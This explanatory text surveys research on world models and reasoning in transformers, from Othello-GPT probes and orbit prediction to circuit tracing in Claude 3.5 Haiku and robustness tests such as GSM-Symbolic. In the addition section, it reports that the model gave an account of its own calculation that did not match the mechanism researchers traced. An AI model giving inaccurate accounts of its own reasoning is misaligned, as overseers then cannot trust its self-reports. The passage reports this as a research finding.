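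Li and colleagues made 1,000 changes of this kind that produced boards possible in real play, and 1,000 that produced impossible ones. After each change, they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it for possible boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for impossible ones. The impossible boards are better evidence because the model cannot have memorized which moves follow a position that never occurs.

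### Mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the earlier linear probes had failed. They had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while the best linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" reached 75%.

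The reason is the same as in the example of the form that is valid only if the applicant ticks exactly one of two boxes. A disc is white if either it belongs to the player about to move or Black is about to move, but not both. No single weighted sum can compute the disc's colour from those two facts, but a probe with an extra layer can. The model's own coding suits its task better, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

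The discovery made interventions much simpler. Li and colleagues had needed many small corrections to change one square, but Nanda and colleagues just added a vector to the model's activity in each layer:

new activity = old activity + (strength × direction for "mine")

Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

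Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, which the board alone does not explain. They suggest that the network has also learned simpler rules for crowded boards, where an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The board still mattered late in the game, since interventions at that stage worked almost as well as at other stages.

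Other researchers obtained similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that changing the linear representation at certain layers, about halfway through the model, altered the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

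### How much of the board can a probe get without the flips?

An accuracy of 75% sounds respectable, but it may require very little. A person who noted which player placed each disc, and ignored every later change of color, would also get many squares right. In October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how many. Garg trained simple programs on summaries of the moves, including who had played on each square and how long ago, but without any simulation of flips. Their accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely, and the gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. A probe's score then becomes

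share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a probe with an extra layer that read black and white, this was (0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.45.

| What the probe read | Probe accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty (linear) | 74% | 80% | None |
| Black, white or empty (extra layer) | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 99% | 81% | 92% |

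The linear black-and-white probe scored below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. The 45% for the probe with an extra layer is a lower bound, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used. Li and colleagues' probe reached about 98%, which would recover roughly 90% of the headroom if the test positions were comparable.

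The "mine" and "theirs" reading passes easily. Garg acknowledges that a better shortcut that approximated the flips would raise the floor and reduce the 92%. However, the evidence for a board in Othello-GPT includes interventions as well as probes, and the interventions changed the moves as predicted.

### The same moves on different boards

In ordinary Othello, each list of moves leads to only one board. In February 2026, Chawla and colleagues trained small transformers on mixtures of two games, so that the list of moves no longer always determined the board. In one variant, a player who traps a row of discs flips only the two at its ends. If Black traps four white discs, ordinary Othello turns all four black, while the variant leaves the middle two white. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the model never receives a label identifying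 the game.

The best prediction in such a case averages the move probabilities for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. As an invented example, suppose both games are equally likely, and 8 moves are legal in ordinary Othello and 10 in the variant. Since the training games consist of random legal moves, a move legal in both should get a probability of 0.5/8 + 0.5/10, or about 11%, and a move legal only in ordinary Othello should get 0.5/8, or about 6%.

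The model used largely the same representation of the board for both games, and directions found with probes for one game worked nearly as well for changing the represented board in the other. The representations differed mainly on squares where the two games' boards were likely to disagree. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a few components in the fourth and fifth of the model's eight layers. They steered these components on lists of moves that fitted both games. Without steering, 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in only one game was on moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering one way raised this share to 68%, and steering the other way reduced it to 1%. Steering a different component in the fifth layer had no effect.

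In another mixture, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The model's representations of the two boards looked unrelated until a single rotation of the vectors made them nearly identical. This would not have happened if the representations were tied to particular tokens.

A third variant removes trapped discs from the board. Its random games soon depart from ordinary Othello, and of 20 million training games, Chawla and colleagues expected only about 19 to be legal in both after ten moves. When they gave the model a longer list of moves that was legal in both, it mostly treated the list as ordinary Othello. In the fifth layer, a probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while one for the variant's board was only 67% accurate. Treating the list as ordinary Othello is reasonable given the training data, but it is wrong when the variant's rules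 apply. A model might make the same kind of mistake about a hospital with an unusual practice.

These models therefore draw different conclusions from the same moves depending on which rules apply, as far as the moves reveal them. This is more than a fixed response to co-text. However, the experiments covered only pairs of games in equal proportions and one transformer design, whereas ordinary text mixes many unstated rules.

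### Moves that break the rules

A model may represent the board well and still break the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) sorts Othello-GPT's illegal moves into three classes: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The total probability that the model gave to illegal moves was low early in the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

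This is consistent with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the model's most probable move. At that stage, the model's top choice is almost always legal, but a program that picked moves at random according to the model's probabilities would play an illegal one about once in 14 attempts.

Linear probes on the model's activity accurately distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also separated the three classes. But Cao and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this information, leaving interventions to later work. Their results show that the model's activity contains traces of the rules, which is a weaker finding than the one about the board.

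The training data also make a large difference. Li and colleagues trained a second version on a far smaller collection of about 112,000 championship games, and its top move was illegal about 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Keyon Vafa and others, who found that this version treats the same board differently when different openings lead to it. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Both versions had the same network design, but expert games cover a narrow range of positions, and the second version apparently relied on what usually happens in them.

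### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would go beyond describing them, as Kepler did, and learn Newton's law of gravitation.

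They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. To find out what the model had learned, they used a method that they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate in one way and not another when a few examples leave several possibilities open. Despite its name, the method does not read internal activity. It works as follows:

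1. The researchers choose a description of the hidden state. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state.
3. They train a fresh copy of the model on a few examples of each task.
4. They collect each copy's answers for new cases.
5. They check whether the copies treat cases with the same or similar states alike, and cases with different states differently.

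A simpler example is a walker who starts at position 1 on a line with five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Suppose a task assigns each position a fixed label, 0 or 1, chosen at random. A model that represents the position should give both sequences the same label, even if it has seen only one of them in the task. If it often gives different labels to sequences that end at the same position, it must be extrapolating from something else.

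The orbit model did badly on this test. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that summarized its answers. The best formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out distance. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where ∝ means "is proportional to", and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

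Part of this test may be unfair. The force formula requires the planet's mass, but little can be inferred about that mass from positions alone, because it hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. This cannot explain the formulas that omit distance, since distance can be inferred from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello models treat identical boards alike, where a score of 1 means they always do. Their transformer scored 0.70 after training on Othello, about the same as one trained only on the small tasks, and it confused different boards more often. The models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that such models often recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

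This is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which show that a model used a representation of the board to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model builds on that representation when it learns something new, and a model may do the first without the second.

### Changing the design of the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighboring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. A model without an accurate map of space can hardly calculate distances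 or a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

Even then, the model learned Kepler's solution rather than Newton's force. With 100 past positions as input, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), while linear probes for the force reached only about 0.9. When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the force became readable with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse became less readable.

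Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves along a line from 10 to 9 in one unit of time and its acceleration is −0.2, its position one unit later will be about 9 − 1 − 0.2 = 7.8. A model that receives only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the path, so to predict the next one it needs something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

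The reply shows that the failure was not inherent in transformers or in learning from sequences, but it does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits around a sun whose mass never changed, and they relied on linear probes without interventions. They also limited the input to two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. The model with the longer input predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have had no reason to prefer the Newtonian model.

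Kepler's solution also goes beyond surface statistics, because an ellipse describes the planet's path rather than which numbers tend to occur together. The model represented something real about orbits, but not what would have helped it work out forces. Asking whether a model "has a world model" can hide this difference, because the same world may have several correct descriptions, each useful for different tasks.

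### From small models to language models

Like the addition network, Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on sequences can learn only surface statistics. The orbit model is a counterexample to the opposite assumption, that a system which predicts almost perfectly must have found the laws behind its data. We can't infer from these models what a given chatbot represents. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the researchers could generate as many games as they liked, whereas people use language to describe nearly everything, often incorrectly.

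Some evidence comes from larger models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid written out as text. The model could then use direction words that the examples had not included. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they assigned the words to directions at random. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another.

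Garg also rechecked published probes reported to read the coordinates of named places from the activity of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Simple programs using only letter combinations in the names reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The probes reached 0.88 for a small version of Llama-2 and 0.91 for a large one, which is 70% and 77% of the possible improvement over spelling. The probes did no better than spelling for places within New York City, where names can include the borough. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Llama-2 represents roughly where places are in the world, but it doesn't support the same claim about places within New York City.

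The results for truth varied in the same way. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a program could tell true from false almost perfectly from the wording alone, so a probe's success there is little evidence that the model represents truth. But a probe trained on those statements was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish-to-English translations, where a program using only the wording was 49% accurate, no better than chance. Something in Llama-2's activity therefore distinguished true statements from false ones across two unrelated subjects. The probe only read that activity, so its accuracy shows that the information was present. Only interventions could show whether the model used it to choose its next word.

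## What happens inside a large language model when an answer takes several steps?

A probe can show that a model's activity contains a fact, but many answers depend on several facts used in order. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person has to work out the state first, unless they have memorized the answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that can help show whether a language model works out the intermediate step or recalls a memorized answer. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024.

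### A substitute model with readable parts

Looking at a model's units one at a time rarely helps, because most respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have units, and so spread each concept over many units. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to stand in for the layers of units between the attention steps.

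The second network consists of features, which are units that stay inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital". Researchers train it to match the output of the original layers, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Without the penalty, the features would probably be as hard to interpret as the original units. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more probable.

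The substitute is imperfect. In a test on a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute's most probable next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts, although the researchers had made the test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original was very confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, and fix the attention weights at the values the original calculated for that prompt. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size roughly indicates how much the features miss.

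The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that prompt. Each arrow has a strength:

influence = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection

A feature's input is the sum of the arrows leading to it, each equal to the source feature's activity times a weight. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" becomes active only if its input exceeds 4. A "Texas" feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and a "name a capital" feature with activity 3 and weight 1 contributes 3. Together they contribute 5, which activates the "Austin" feature, though neither would be enough alone.

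Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the parts that matter least to the output, and the researchers group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Surface statistics could explain this, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" must often appear together in text.

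The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then both appeared to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

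In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not have produced that answer, so the model must have used an intermediate result, the state, which does not appear in the prompt. Swapping in places that are not US states required stronger activation, so the mechanism may be partly specialized for states.

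The graph also contained direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin". The model therefore combined two facts and used a memorized shortcut at the same time, which nobody could have known from the correct answer alone. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from research on the internal workings of language models that these models contain circuits supporting multi-step symbolic reasoning. The Dallas case supports that conclusion, though it has only two steps and both facts are very well known.

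### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

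Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the second line by promoting features for comparisons. These made "like" more probable, which leads naturally to an animal.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they activated features for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These changes affected the last word only if the researchers made them at the line break.

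The researchers then activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a line about the silver moon's gentle light, which the model had originally followed with a line about a peaceful night. With "green" active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" active, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit. Another line written with "rabbit" active ended in "hare", which suggests that the features represent the animal as well as the word.

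Training a model to predict the next token can reward planning ahead. Poets choose words that lead up to their rhymes, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the words before it. Still, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the substitute model lacks features for the other planned words, or the original model doesn't always plan.

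### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

A model could add two-digit numbers by memorizing every sum, or by the method children learn at school, which adds the last digits, carries the one and then adds the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku did neither. Its graph for "36+59=" contained several paths that ran side by side:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
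- Another path fixed the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which in turn activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

A further path gave an estimate of intermediate precision. The results met near the end of the calculation, where the number that fitted all of them got the most support. These invented scores show how an estimate and a last digit can combine:

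| Possible answer | Support from "near 92" | Support from "ends in 5" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 105 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If these were the only possible answers, softmax would give 95 a probability of about 0.81, although the estimate alone favors 92.

Interventions largely confirmed that the paths were separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number near 30 and a number near 59, the estimate of the sum weakened but the last-digit path was unaffected. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, keeping the 9 in the tens place but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Doubling the remaining digit does not explain the opposite test, though. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

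The model needs features for particular pairs of digits because of how its units work. Suppose a single feature had to detect, in one step, that two digits add up to 5. It would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Its input is a sum of separate contributions from each digit, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both give the feature an input above zero, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must do so too, and the feature would respond to a wrong pair. The form that is valid only when exactly one box is ticked posed a similar problem, and an intermediate step again solves it.

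Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so the explanation did not match the calculation the researchers had found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add as training adjusted its parameters, without explanations to imitate. This finding does not settle whether the text that models write before an answer is more reliable.

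### Calculation, lookup or both?

Nikankin and others had earlier studied arithmetic in language models by examining individual neurons. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin's group found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that each narrow down the answer, for example to a certain range or last digit. The rules reinforce one another at the correct answer, so the model produces it.

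Critics could take this as proof that models only imitate arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules, but they also traced how simple rules about the inputs feed into more precise rules about the sum, so they call the mechanism a "graph of heuristics". They agree that it is unlike a program that computes the answer in one orderly sequence, since almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

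The mechanism involves both lookup and calculation. The model has memorized that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, as has anyone who does the sum on paper. Combining that digit with an estimate of the sum's size is calculation by any ordinary standard. This method needs far less memory than storing every sum, because there are only 100 pairs of last digits but 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

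Unlike the school method, this one is reliable only if the estimate is close enough. Suppose the model has calculated that the sum ends in 5. If it estimates the sum at 92, the nearest candidate is 95, which is correct. If it estimates 89, the nearest candidate is 85, which is ten too low. The small network that added on a clock with 113 hours had an exact procedure for its whole task. Ameisen and colleagues mention research by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggesting that language models also add partly by rotation, using several clocks and a separate representation of size.

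The pair feature was also active outside questions about sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year next. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, though nothing in the reference mentions addition. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. This is good evidence against the idea that the model had merely memorized strings such as "36+59=95".

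### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure measures how often the method worked, not how often the model reasons in steps. The published cases show that such mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they cannot show how common the mechanisms are, because the researchers chose which successes to publish.

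Even a successful graph covers only part of the calculation. The largest substitute model for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the output of the original layers with an average error of 21.7%. One layer after an intervention, its response was fairly similar to the original's, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Anthropic adds that it takes a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas current models often write thousands of words before they answer.

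Another serious gap is that the graphs treat attention weights as fixed. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

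Outsiders could not check the results directly, because Anthropic does not publish the parameters of its Claude models. In May 2025, Anthropic released software that draws such graphs for models with public parameters (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations.

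### Do other models plan their rhymes?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for planning. A model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word and that also shapes the words leading up to it so that the later word fits. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" only if it is going to write a word such as "accountant".

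The experiment used five Qwen-3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". These models had features for the word after the article, such as "accountant". Setting those features to zero made "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five made it more probable, even in medium-sized models that usually failed. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

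When writing couplets, the Qwen models mostly began the second line with little planning. Near its end, they attended back to the end of the first line and picked up the sound to rhyme with. Anthropic had originally expected Claude to work this way. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words did. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model did seem to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

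Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with two different rhymes, then added it to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Google's Gemma 2 had originally written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when the researchers shifted its activity toward words like "light".

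Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. The researchers conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, though more weakly than larger ones.

These results are less contradictory than they look. In most models, the push worked well only on the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so changing how the model represents it may be much like changing the word itself. A model that attended to that word shortly before the end of the second line would respond to the change and might still choose a fitting word such as "golden". It would then be planning two or three words ahead rather than a whole line.

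Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the role of the line break in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They copied in the activity at that point from a run with a different rhyme and checked whether the second line took on the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it did in 63% of attempts when they copied the activity at the most effective layer. This estimate is rough, with a range of 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models, copying the activity had almost no effect.

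In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information at that point. Planning at the line break, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is therefore not a general property of language models. Size alone does not produce it either, since the 70-billion-parameter model did not do it. All the models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results do not show the limits of what current models can plan.

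### Several circuits for one task

People who describe "the circuit" for a task assume that the model has only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption, mainly on GPT-2. One task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". A search program looked for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections switched off. The program then searched again, with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

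Two circuits both answered every test sentence correctly. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. Across 20 searches for such circuits, the average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues still consider such circuits meaningful, but each one shows only one way that part of the model can do the task, and the whole model may also do it in other ways. Their circuits differ from attribution graphs, which trace the influences on one prompt without switching off the rest of the model, but the warning applies to both. The swap to California shows that the path through Texas affects the answer, but there may be other paths besides that one and the direct one that Lindsey and colleagues found.

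In another experiment, they identified three connections in GPT-2 that were important for the task. Cutting any one of them left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who cut only one connection at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Patterns without a function

Signs of reasoning can also have little to do with how a model gets its answers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied latent reasoning models, which are experimental language models that carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had reported that one such model, Coconut, seemed to explore several routes through a network of facts at once. In another, CODI, they could read off intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

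Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 versions of these models and several control models. One control used fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back into itself, so it lacked the mechanism that was supposed to explain the search. It still showed the same search pattern, and in arithmetic it contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI did.

The researchers then removed Coconut's intermediate vectors. Its accuracy on the network problems fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so the apparent search was not needed for the answers. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the vectors mattered for those problems.

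These models were small and specialized, and the results from them don't overturn the findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are based on interventions as well as readable features.

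## Do the answers stay right when the problem is reworded or enlarged?

Few people can change the internal activity of the strongest commercial models, because the companies keep the parameters private, but anyone can test a model by changing the question. If a model tracks the structure of a problem, renaming the people in it should not affect the answer, while changing a relevant number should. A larger version of the problem should take more work but no new ability. A model that relies on a shortcut will probably fail some of these tests.

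Scores on such tests still need interpretation. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from cognitive science between performance and competence. Performance is what someone does on a test, such as the score they get. Competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure. A student who saw the answers in advance can perform well without competence, while a competent student may perform badly because they can't read the examiner's handwriting.

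In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) found a clear example of a shortcut. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and two other older models diagrams of pulley systems, written as computer code, and asked how many times each system multiplies the pulling force. The models ignored ceiling height and rope thickness, which make no difference, but their estimates depended mostly on the number of pulleys, even though some pulleys only redirect the rope and add no force.

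Systems with more pulleys tend to multiply force more, so the estimates correlated with the correct values. But only 23% to 26% of the estimates were exactly right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible values. The models could usually tell a working system from one with randomly scattered parts. They did no better than guessing when the parts of the useless system were connected but transferred no force to the weight.

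### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic word problems. Developers long used it to measure progress, but the problems and their answers may be in the training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

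Suppose a problem reads, "Anna bakes 40 rolls in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many does she bake?" The answer is 120. If Anna becomes Omar and 40 becomes 35, the method is the same and the answer is 105.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models and reported that all did worse on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Each model's score also varied across sets of 100 versions. For Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the highest and lowest scores were more than 12 percentage points apart.

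The researchers then added a clause that looked relevant but was not. In Anna's problem, it might be that six of her afternoon rolls came out slightly burnt. She still bakes 120, but a model that subtracts the six answers 114. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and showing the models worked solutions to the same problem did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the problems in the training data contained only necessary information, so the models had learned to use every number. They concluded that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

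Those models' errors when an irrelevant clause was added are good evidence that they don't reason in a context-sensitive way, even though people make similar errors. The evidence from changing names and numbers is weaker. With only 100 original problems, a model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. Contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had believed, the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. Accounting for this difference in number size explained the change in four of the eight models.

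The remaining failures had various causes. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, seemed to have trouble mainly with arithmetic, because its drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation. For the models Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses.

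Renaming seems to have little effect on newer models' accuracy. In a small trial in *INDUCTION* (2026), researchers replaced every symbol in 30 logic problems with a nonsense word such as "Blorp". GPT-5.2 then solved 22 problems, up from 20, and Gemini 3 solved 10, down from 12. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), models predict how a simulated software service, such as a bank, will respond after someone changes it. Renaming the parts of the code lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points on responses affected by the change to the service.

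Other irrelevant changes still cause errors. In 106 of the software scenarios, the change had no effect on any later response, so the models could have repeated the old responses and been right. Even with feedback, they got only 82% to 85% of these responses right. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling the conditions of a logic problem significantly lowered accuracy, although their order doesn't affect the answer. When the second half of a problem repeated the first half with new names, the models rarely detected the repetition, and the problem was about as hard for them as one with twice as many different conditions.

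### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, another paper from Apple drew much more attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs to another of three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
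- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

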